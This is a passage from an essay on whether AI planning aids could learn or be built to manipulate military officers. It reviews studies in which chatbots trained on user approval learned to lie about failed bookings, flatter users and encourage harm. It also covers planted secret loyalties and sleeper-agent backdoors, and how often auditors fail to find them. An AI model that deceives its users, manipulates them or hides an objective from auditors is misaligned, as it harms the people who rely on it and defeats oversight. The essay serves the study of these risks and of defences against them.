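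So promotion probably does track competence to some degree, and more closely in some jobs than in others. But the aid ranks plans rather than officers. A record of good officers rising shows that the link holds when people plan in their usual way, but it is much weaker evidence about plans that software has picked out of a hundred for their effect on a report. Even if the defender is right and the correlation across the 99 ordinary plans is 0.9 instead of 0.3, the expected mission value of the aid's first choice improves only from −0.75 to about −0.5 with the showpiece still on the list.

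## Can an aid learn to influence its user without anyone intending it?

The colonel in the road example had fixed opinions, and the aid only chose plans to suit them. Real officers change as they work with software. They come to trust it, stop checking some things, or start using its terms to describe the enemy. If developers train an aid on what these officers think of it, the training can reward the aid for changing the officers, even though nobody asked for that.

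### How training can reward influence

Suppose an aid drafts 100 routine supply and movement plans a week for a staff officer, who accepts or rejects each one. The developers train it to get more plans accepted. At first, every draft includes a note on what is uncertain, such as a bridge that nobody has inspected since the rains. The notes prompt the officer to check, and the officer accepts 70 drafts a week.

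The aid's behavior varies during training, and the variations that succeed become more common, so some officers start to get drafts without notes. An officer who gets them is suspicious in the first week and accepts only 65. But most of the plans are sound and nothing goes wrong, so by the second week the officer has stopped checking and accepts 85 drafts a week from then on, including a few that depend on a bad bridge.

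If the developers count acceptances over ten weeks, drafts with notes score 700 and drafts without them score 830 (65 in the first week and 85 in each of the other nine). Training therefore removes the notes. The drafts without notes changed the officer's habits, the officer then accepted more drafts, and training reinforced the drafts that came before those acceptances. This can happen even if the software has no concept of a careless officer.

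The result depends on how long a period the training scores cover. If the developers score each version on a new officer's first week alone, the notes score higher, by 70 to 65. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this effect with a model in which a person's way of judging can change at every step. In one example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first conspiracy video (−100) but, once converted, loves each later one (+100). A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen breaks even after two videos and gains from the third onwards, so training over three or more videos favours converting him.

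Training an aid only on immediate reactions doesn't prevent all influence, because some kinds work at once and do their damage later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks today and makes users distrust the site tomorrow. An aid that marks every draft "urgent" might win quick approvals for a week, until the officer learns to ignore the label. Training on single weeks would favour the label, while training on ten weeks could take the later harm into account. A short training horizon therefore removes some slow influence but leaves the quick tricks, while a long one can remove quick tricks but leaves room for slow influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

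### Side effects and incentives

An aid can also change its user merely as a side effect. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a test for distinguishing side effects from changes the system has an incentive to cause, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) restate in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The test starts with the system's best policy and changes one variable, such as the officer's habit of checking, to the value it would have had if the system had acted differently, while everything else stays the same. If the expected score would change, the system has an incentive to control that variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) frames the test as whether the choice would matter if the system could influence that variable independently of everything else.

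A quicker check is to draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An incentive to control the officer's habits is possible only if a path runs from the aid's drafts, through those habits, to the score. The example has such a path, because a careless officer accepts more drafts. If a separate panel of planners scored the drafts and the officer had no say in the result, the drafts might still make the officer careless as a side effect, but training would not push towards more carelessness.

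An aid tuned to promotion can affect the evaluation report through its drafts, which shape the colonel's beliefs. It could shade its estimates towards what the colonel already thinks, but over months of briefings it could also lead the colonel to value whatever this battalion finds easy to deliver.

Software can also have an incentive without acting on it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where an algorithm changes the distribution of its own future inputs, as an aid does when it changes the officers it will later serve. They call an incentive "hidden" when the learner behaves as if it were absent, which is different from an objective hidden from users. They worry that an innocent change to the training method can make a learner start responding to such an incentive.

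Researchers tested this with a small game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point in the current round but adds a full point in the next, so a program that always cooperates does better in the long run. The researchers trained the program only on its score in the current round, so it should never have cooperated. Programs trained with simple versions of the method behaved as expected almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often cooperated, although each was still learning only from its current round. This happened because the replacement step favoured programs that were already benefiting from their own earlier moves.

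Even without this selection, a common method called Q-learning failed the test in three of five runs, in which the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. So scoring a system only on the present does not guarantee that it has learned nothing about the future.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made it more accurate, but also made it change the simulated readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that a system may look safe because it performs poorly. The researchers programmed the simulated readers to grow more interested in whatever they saw, so the experiment shows how a learner can exploit this effect, but not how strong it is in people.

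### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the best-known early test with language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and had it talk with simulated users. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best and worst conversations and repeated the process. The conversations covered four situations:

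- A user tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, talks to a therapy chatbot. It learned to encourage users who would reward encouragement.
- A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
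- A user asks a political question. The chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The smoking case is the closest to the full loop, because the simulated user acts on the advice, enjoys the result and rates later replies more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic. The booking case is easier to imagine in practice. A planning aid might ask another system for a drone flight over a crossing, get an error, and present its plan as though the flight had found nothing. An operator who sees only the finished plan would probably reject it if the aid honestly reported that the request had failed.

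In another version of the therapy test, only 2 percent of the users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored no differently than before training. An inspector who sampled its conversations at random would need to read about 150 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one with such a user.

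Attempts to correct the behaviour during training had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little in the therapy test, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers also had another model filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking test, this stopped the chatbot from lying about tickets but taught it to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at catching. The equivalent in a headquarters would be an aid that never falsely reports a drone flight but often finds reasons why the commander doesn't need one.

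The study is limited because its users were simulated, the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, and the model was small and is now old, although several versions of Google's Gemma 2 gave similar results. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps, where theory predicts more scope for slow influence. They found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, which they attributed to unstable training. So there is experimental evidence that training on approval can produce quick deception, but much less evidence that it can produce a sustained effort to change someone over weeks.

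### Flattery in deployed systems

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The tendency to agree with or flatter users is called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that several changes together had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift worse. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the causes.

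OpenAI's tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. Those users were the best placed to complain about the flattery, but they were unlikely to do so because it pleased them.

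In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But by Carroll and colleagues' reasoning, it could also reward slower influence that satisfies people by changing their standards.

The GPT-4o episode shows that training can make a widely used model tell people what they like to hear, but it does not show that the model changed them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of such change in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They gave eleven models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had voted that the writer was at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51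 percent of these cases.

Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version affirmed the user's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other did not. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or repair the damage. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues report similar conclusions from three experiments with 2,405 people in the version that *Science* published in March 2026.

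So flattering advice changes people's judgement, people reward it, and at least one company has trained on such rewards. None of these studies has followed the whole loop with real users. Cheng and colleagues' participants may have given higher ratings because they enjoyed the flattery, whether or not it had changed their minds. In that case training would still produce an aid that flatters, and the changes in its users would be a side effect. The distinction matters to a developer looking for a remedy, but the effect on a commander who has become too sure of a plan is the same.

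The flattering chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or their point of view. For a commander, the other party is often the enemy. An aid that approves a commander's plan and says little about how the enemy might respond would be pleasant to use, but it could get soldiers killed.

### How persuasive current systems are

An aid must be capable of influencing people before it can learn to do so, and current systems are very capable. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to research them. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points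 further than professional canvassers did.

In a separate test with real money, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

The models' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one version to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had been making things up. This is a problem for a headquarters, because officers ask planning aids for a lot of information quickly,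 and the models were most persuasive when they could provide it that way.

An officer's knowledge of war may give only partial protection against an aid's influence. In the experiments, the models outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

The models' effect also mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. So a single conversation with an aid would probably have little effect left by the end of a tour. But an operator may consult an aid every day, and nobody in the study had repeated conversations of that kind.

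The researchers had told these models to persuade, so the results show what a system could do if training pushed it towards influence, but they don't show that training would push it that way. Still, they make Williams and colleagues' findings harder to dismiss as quirks of a small model, because today's models have far more persuasive skill that training could build on.

### Would this happen in a headquarters?

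Some commanders already consult commercial chatbots. In 2025 Major General William "Hank" Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately". Wilkins reports in *Top US Army General Says He’s Letting ChatGPT Make Military Decisions* that Taylor was using ChatGPT for military and personal decisions that affected soldiers under his command. The headline goes further than Taylor's quoted remarks. He says he wants to make better decisions at the right time, which suggests that he still makes them himself, and he doesn't mention targets or plans of attack.

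A defender of military software could reply that an aid for combat planning is nothing like ChatGPT. If the army freezes the software after training, the aid cannot learn from its operators. In the supply example, a frozen aid would keep attaching its notes however the officer reacted. The reply is strong, and it may settle the matter for a small, purpose-built planner that never changes.

But freezing a model also preserves whatever it has already learned. An aid built on a commercial language model may already have habits learned from the approval of millions of civilians, and can flatter a general who has never rated its answers. The effect would be less personal than in the supply example, since the model has learned what pleases people in general and not what makes this particular officer careless.

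Selection can have the same effect as training. Suppose an army gives slightly different frozen versions of an aid to twenty battalions. Every quarter, it replaces the four versions with the lowest acceptance rates with copies of the four with the highest, and the contractor makes small changes to the rest. No single copy learns, but the process is close to the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested. A version that makes officers careless would tend to spread, because they would accept more of its advice. The people running the programme might not realise that they were training anything, though with only four rounds of selection a year, chance would dominate the results for a long time.

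A military aid used in only one headquarters may well have too few users to learn from. One staff officer who gets out of the habit of checking is a single example, which would be hard to distinguish from chance in training. Effects are easier to detect in larger groups. If half of 100 officers got notes and half didn't, a gap between 70 and 85 acceptances a week would be obvious within a month. If 2 percent of Maven's 100,000 users approved drafts too easily, that would be 2,000 people, while in a headquarters of 30 it would be fewer than one.

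Feedback may also be scarce, because officers at war don't stop to rate their software. But a system can record which drafts officers accept without asking them for ratings, and developers who lack better feedback could be more tempted to train on that record.

The shortage of promotion decisions is a bigger obstacle for an aid that learns directly from them. An aid experimenting on real colonels would need decades to learn what changes their minds. Developers could speed this up with software that predicts evaluation reports from plans. But then the aid would learn to write plans for which the software predicts good reports, and it would learn to change a colonel's mind only if the developers had simulated a colonel whose opinions can change. An aid is therefore more likely to learn to influence colonels from their daily acceptance of its drafts than from their promotions.

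### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the officer being advised score the aid. An independent panel could mark a sample of drafts without knowing which ones the officer accepted. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the individual paid raters who will judge it, so it can't exploit their personal weaknesses as it can a user's. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. The panel also takes the time of experienced planners, who are scarce in any army, and it might miss local facts that the officer knows.

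Developers could instead keep the officer's judgement but change which version of the officer it comes from. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing that version and find flaws in all of them. The table shows how many acceptances four of these rules would count in the supply example.

| Whose judgement counts | With notes | Without notes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's in each week, over ten weeks | 700 | 830 | Rewards slow influence |
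| The officer's at the end, applied to all ten weeks | 700 | 850 | Counts anything that wins the officer over |
| The officer's at the start, applied to all ten weeks | 700 | 650 | Locks in the officer's first opinions |
| The officer's in the first week only | 70 | 65 | Leaves quick tricks such as false urgency |

The third rule gives the right answer here because the officer began with good habits. If the officer had started out careless or with a mistaken theory about the enemy, the aid would have kept catering to that. Asking the officer again every few months might not help, because by then the aid could have reinforced the officer's original view.

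Farquhar and colleagues propose a more general method, the *path-specific objective*. Developers first identify the "delicate" parts of the world, meaning those that the system should have no incentive to control. Training then counts only the effects of an action on the score that do not pass through a delicate part. To calculate this, developers estimate how the delicate parts would have changed under some default behaviour, and score the system as though those parts had changed that way whatever the system did.

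In the simplest demonstration, a robot tries to reach an ice cream. The long route earns 1 point because the ice cream melts on the way. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The robot can clear the way by pushing the person into a river, and ordinary training teaches it to do so. If the person's position is marked as delicate, training scores every move as though the person will stay put. Pushing then gains nothing, and the robot takes the long route for 1 point.

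In the supply example, the developers would mark the officer's habit of checking as delicate and assume that it stays as it was in the first week. Over ten weeks, drafts without notes would then score 650 and drafts with notes 700, so the aid would keep the notes. The officer would actually accept 700 drafts instead of 830. The contractor would have to explain to the buyer why 70 percent acceptance is better than the 83 percent a rival reports.

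The method removes the incentive to cause a change, but a system can still exploit a change it didn't cause. If the person falls into the river by accident, the robot takes the short route. Similarly, an aid that takes the officer's present habits as its new baseline might still drop the notes if the officer stops checking out of exhaustion.

It also doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tried it on the simulated news recommender, where it slowed the drift in readers' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. But the interests still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that it comes to no harm unless something deliberately pushes on it. An officer's vigilance may not be stable in this sense, because people can relax around any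 tool that is usually right.

In practice, the hardest part is estimating what would have happened anyway. Experiments alone can't measure path-specific effects that span more than one step, so developers need a simulation and further assumptions. This was easy for the news recommender, which was itself a simulation. For a staff officer, developers would need a credible model of how vigilance changes over weeks of real work, and they would have to observe habits that leave few records.

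Some influence is worth having. A good aid might teach an officer to spot decoys, and the officer might then accept more of its drafts for sound reasons. If the developers mark all of the officer's beliefs as delicate, the aid gets no reward for teaching. Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing only the influence that every version of the person, before and after, would prefer to having no system. In several of their examples, the only policy that passes this test is to do nothing. Developers could mark the habit of checking as delicate and leave knowledge of decoys open to influence. But they would have to make that choice for each aid, and they may disagree with commanders about which changes in an officer are improvements.

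## Can a designer hide an objective in an aid, and can an auditor find it?

An aid can learn to influence its users without anyone intending it, but at least one company has sold that kind of influence on purpose. Practice Fusion made software that American doctors used to keep patients' records and that showed them alerts with advice on treatment. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company asked a major opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department paid the money and helped design the alert. Practice Fusion told the opioid maker to expect a good return on its payment.

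The company admitted this in January 2020 and agreed to pay $145 million in all. According to Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020), this was the Justice Department's first criminal action against a maker of health-record software. The opioid maker appears in the settlement only as "Pharma Co. X".

Most of the money settled civil claims, which remain allegations. Some of the claims concerned thirteen other sponsored alerts. The government alleged that drug companies had chosen the medical guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria for when a doctor would see one, and sometimes written the text. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. Between 2014 and 2019 doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped design, but the department did not estimate how many they would have written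 anyway.

Federal prosecutors in Vermont and California investigated Practice Fusion with help from the FBI and the health department's inspector general. The Justice Department's statement describes evidence about payments, design discussions and sales pitches, but does not explain what first drew investigators' attention to the company. The settlement required Practice Fusion to publish documents about its conduct, and the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History* links to a website with more than 400 of them. A doctor who saw only the alert had none of this evidence and would have struggled to work out what the alert was for.

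The software was also officially certified. Practice Fusion allegedly got the certification by concealing that several versions could not export patients' records in the required form. But the requirements the department describes cover functions such as data export and standard vocabularies, so even an honest certification might have missed the sponsored alerts.

### What carries over to a military aid

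Hiding an objective took very little technology, because the sponsors could get much of what they wanted by deciding when an alert appeared. Similarly, a maker of reconnaissance drones could pay the vendor of a planning aid to have it suggest another drone flight whenever confidence in a target falls below 95 percent instead of 80. Each suggestion would look prudent, and some of the extra flights would be useful.

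The penalties might deter such a deal, depending on the odds of getting caught. For the opioid alert alone, Practice Fusion received nearly $1 million, then paid a criminal fine of $25.4 million and forfeited the payment it had received. A company that cared only about money would expect to lose on such a deal if its chance of getting caught were above about 4 percent. Whether a military vendor's chance would be that high depends on who can look inside the aid.

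The prosecutors had advantages that a military investigator may lack. Medicine has accepted standards for judging an alert, while there is seldom a known best plan for taking a town. Doctors also write enough prescriptions for an analyst to compare those written with and without an alert, whereas a battalion makes far fewer comparable decisions. Practice Fusion also took money, which leaves records. An aid tuned to help commanders win promotion might leave no such records, because its vendor could profit just from keeping them satisfied as customers.

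### Who might plant an objective

A vendor wants the army to renew its contract, and the people who use an aid are likely to influence that decision. The vendor could tune the aid to please them, or to favour plans that depend on the vendor's other products, which would make the vendor harder to replace. In the promotion case, the vendor could also benefit later, because a battalion commander who rises may help decide what the army buys. This motive is an inference from ordinary commercial interests.

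A headquarters may want statistics that look good. For example, a command that reports the readiness of partner forces to its capital could commission an aid that rates every doubtful case as "ready". The staff might call this setting priorities, but the objective would still be hidden from the ministers who read the totals. A political faction might want an aid that recommends officers loyal to it for posts near the capital.

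*AI Integrity* (2026) profiles four kinds of attacker. Nation states have very high technical skill and few budget limits. They would first need to gain access, which they could do through network intrusion, a recruited insider or a compromised supplier, and they risk diplomatic consequences or sanctions if caught. Insiders have less money but already have access to the training infrastructure, and they risk prosecution. The other two are terrorists and misaligned AI systems pursuing goals that emerged in their own training.

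These profiles leave out a company that tampers with its own product and a customer that asks it to. Practice Fusion and its sponsor are examples, and neither had to break in. Such companies and customers are also more plausible sources of a promotion objective than an adversary, who would probably use the aid in the road example to get the road closed rather than to get the battalion commander promoted.

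### Secret loyalties

The most ambitious kind of planted objective is a *secret loyalty*. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state or an AI company executive. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of that paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally, which excludes tendencies a model picks up by accident.

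Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the political case for worrying about this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), which examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. According to Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), they argue that secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions are a key risk factor. A coup usually needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or inform on the others. Suppose a general wants thirty battalions out of the capital on a certain night. Asking thirty commanders to join a plot would be dangerous. If their planning aids were loyal to the general, each commander might get a sensible-looking exercise plan that took the battalion out of the city, without knowing there was a plot to report.

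One objection is that this is still some way off. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* argues that such attacks become potentially catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A loyal system could then pass its loyalty to the systems it helps build. The objection is reasonable for coups, but lesser harms, such as those from the opioid alert, need much less capability.

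Planting a loyalty may also be hard. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* points out that giving a model a general aim could take substantially more training data than teaching it a fixed response to a fixed phrase. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, models learned a fixed response quickly and gave it every time, while a loyalty to one politician took far more training and appeared in only about 70 percent of the conversations where it should have. But the loyalty almost never appeared where it shouldn't, so planting one doesn't necessarily cause conspicuous bad behaviour elsewhere.

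The fullest reply comes from *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, which takes the threat seriously but gives five reasons why it should be easier to defend against than misalignment, meaning goals that arise in training without anyone planting them:

- Defenders could run an attacker's method themselves and learn what traces it leaves. The post calls this a weak claim.
- An attacker would probably direct an AI system to do the technical work, so defenders could watch for those instructions.
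- Models from different companies are unlikely to share the same loyalty, so they can check each other's work.
- Catching a culprit once makes that person's next attempt much harder.
- There are few plausible principals, perhaps 25 of high priority, or 500 to 2,000 more if defenders include every insider with access to training.

These are good reasons when the beneficiary is a particular general or government, but most of them fail in the promotion case. Aids from three vendors could all favour their users' promotion if all three had learned from the approval of the same ambitious officers. An auditor could work through a list of 25 suspects without finding the principal, because the beneficiary is whoever is using the aid. If the army dismissed one vendor for tuning its aid this way, the next vendor would have the same motive. So even a deliberately planted promotion objective would be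 hard to eliminate for many of the same reasons as misalignment.

The sources also disagree about how practical a search would be. According to the post, the number of principals is manageable. Lamerton and Roger note that an auditor must also guess the conditions under which the loyalty appears, and that each combination of principal and condition takes about 20 test conversations. With 25 principals and 40 possible conditions, that is 20,000 conversations, which a defence ministry could afford. With 2,000 principals, it is 1.6 million, and people or software must then judge whether each answer is suspicious.

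The closest documented case of a hidden objective in a widely used model was probably an accident. In July 2025 outsiders found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up the stated views of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to information the model had about who made it. The incident shows that a deployed model can favour one person's views without its users being told, but it is not evidence that anyone deliberately made the model loyal to him.

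### From Sleeper Agents to blind audits

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared, then put them through safety training. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, the planted behaviour could survive, and training against bad behaviour sometimes hid it instead of removing it. So an army cannot assume that a vendor's routine safety training has removed behaviour that someone planted in a model earlier.

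Samuel Marks and colleagues then tested whether investigators could find a planted aim without knowing what it was. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), they trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking (getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and not to admit it. Four teams with different levels of access investigated the model blind, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One technique that could recover the objective was sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Lamerton and Roger write that questioning the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, though *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes the results as mixed.

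Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the test used one model with one objective, and teams that have learned the answer can't take it again. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to try to get around these limits. They planted 14 behaviours across 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and trained the versions not to confess. They replaced the human teams with an AI investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was hidden. They ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools, and counted a run as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

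| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat window | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Chat | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | Model internals | 22.3% |
| Starting many answers for the model to finish | Control of raw input | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's side of many conversations | Control of raw input | 53.2% |
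| Having the model continue many pieces of plain text | Control of raw input | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second AI model drafted the prompts. This made a large difference. Without it, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the attempts where the investigator could have used plain-text continuation on its own, it never tried.

These averages combine groups of models with very different results. On the hardest group, the success rate fell to 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group best resembles the systems auditors will face.

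Two of the planted behaviours are close to what a promotion aid might do. Some models deferred to users who were wrong, as an aid might defer to a colonel. The investigator found this in 17 of 64 attempts with ordinary chat and in 41 of 64 with the Petri transcripts. Other models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the AI company, and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed these models, and none of the tools for examining their internals helped. Having the model write the user's messages worked much better, because the imaginary users kept claiming to work at Anthropic, so the investigator knew whom to ask about. The investigator found the favouritism this way in 29 of 32 attempts on the models less thoroughly trained to hide it.

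The scoring was generous. An auditor who gives a commander ten suspicions, most of them wrong, leaves a lot of work to do. Every model in the test also had something to find, so the results do not show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model with nothing to find. But the investigator was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) has since reported 59 percent on the same benchmark with an add-on that trains models to report behaviours they have learned. It gives 53 percent for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58 percent for their best tool, so the size of the advance is unclear.

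### What an auditor can learn from outputs

An auditor who sees only outputs has to provoke the hidden behaviour or come across it by chance, which is unlikely when the behaviour is narrow. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted behaviour connected to Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model generate 512 passages without a prompt, only one was related to it. At that rate, an auditor would need about 1,500 passages for a 95 percent chance of seeing one, and would then have to recognise it among the rest.

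Lamerton and Roger show that detecting a hidden objective depends heavily on what the auditor already suspects. Their models encouraged users to take extreme action in favour of a particular politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would help that politician. Auditors failed to find this loyalty when they knew only that the model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty, and also when they knew the conditions but not the politician. None of their 3,150 answers, across seven models and five techniques, revealed it. When auditors knew the politician's name, the detection rate for each technique was between 0 and 17 percent.

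When given both the name and the conditions, Petri brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of its conversations with the three main models. Even this was not conclusive, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of conversations before anyone had trained it to be loyal. An auditor who could not compare a model with its original version could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it had been trained to be loyal.

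A promotion objective might be easier to confirm than this, because it would affect every close decision. Suppose an auditor has a test copy of a planning aid and writes ten problems, each with two plans that are equally good for the mission but differ in how well they would look in an evaluation report. A neutral aid would rank the better-looking plan first about five times, and the chance of it doing so all ten times is 1 in 1,024. A commander's tour might produce only 20 such decisions, but an auditor can invent as many as the test needs. The hard parts are thinking to test for a promotion objective and finding plans that experienced officers agree are equal.

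### What the weights add

The *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and an auditor who has them can examine a model's internal activity or train a copy of it further. In AuditBench this access was a modest advantage at best, less than one would expect. *Introspection Adapters* reports that the best tool that looked inside the models scored 44 percent, well below the best tools that only controlled the input.

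Part of the trouble was that the investigator often failed to use good evidence. In one case, sparse autoencoders pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, where the model was faking solutions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. In another, the same tool raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16. The useful information was sometimes available, so a more capable or more patient auditor might have got further.

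Newer methods that use the weights have better results on narrower problems. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models it tested. The researchers chose these seven from thirteen because each showed its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and far more often than an ordinary model did. The result therefore applies to behaviour that is easy to see once an auditor uses the right prompt.

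Other methods look for a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the model's weights, without running the model, in all 14 ordinary cases. The models were small, and the method worked less well against backdoors designed to resist it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner, which does run the model, found 36 of 41 tampered models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in five.

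The same paper reports that simple probes of internal activity predicted when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, scoring above 99 percent on a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. The probes worked without anyone identifying the trigger. It is unclear whether they would work as well on a model built to evade them.

This work should be useful to a defence ministry worried about sabotage. It is less useful for detecting an aid tuned to advance careers, which would have no trigger phrase or moment of defection and would bias its advice slightly in the same direction every day. AuditBench's planted behaviours are a better comparison, but they may be too easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour planted in a short burst of extra training may leave clearer traces inside a model than a tendency that emerges gradually.

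### What the training data add

Lamerton and Roger had much more success when they checked their models' training data. They gave an AI monitor 100 randomly chosen training conversations and asked it to rate how worrying each one was. When one conversation in eight was planted, seven got the highest rating, and five of those were planted. When only one in 32 was planted, three got the highest rating, and one of those was planted. Two false alarms matter little to an investigator who needs only one real example to know that something is wrong. When one conversation in 32 is planted, a random sample of 100 has about a 96 percent chance of containing at least one planted conversation.

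The planted conversations were alarming to read because they encouraged political violence. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that harmless-looking data can also pass on a hidden tendency, so inspecting content is not enough. In the promotion case, for example, each record might contain a sensible plan for moving trucks and a note that the commander accepted it. A monitor could read every record without finding a worrying one, because the objective would lie in the pattern of which plans scored well.

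But the data would also include the scores, which gives an auditor an advantage over anyone who studies only the finished model. If the engineers trained the aid on whether each plan's author later became a colonel, the training files would have to include that fact or a score calculated from it. Asking what the score measures is far less work than searching a model's internals, and it might reveal a deliberate promotion objective in an afternoon. It would not reveal an accidental one so directly, because a file that records only "accepted" or "rejected" does not show why officers accepted a plan.

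The auditor also has to know that the files are the ones the vendor used. Practice Fusion allegedly misled its certifier about features that anyone could have tested. Matching files to a training run is harder than testing features, so a dishonest vendor would have more room to mislead. Emails, contracts and engineers' testimony can help, as company records evidently did in the opioid case. They are most useful against a planted objective, because the people who plant one know they are doing it.

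### Why the user may have the least access

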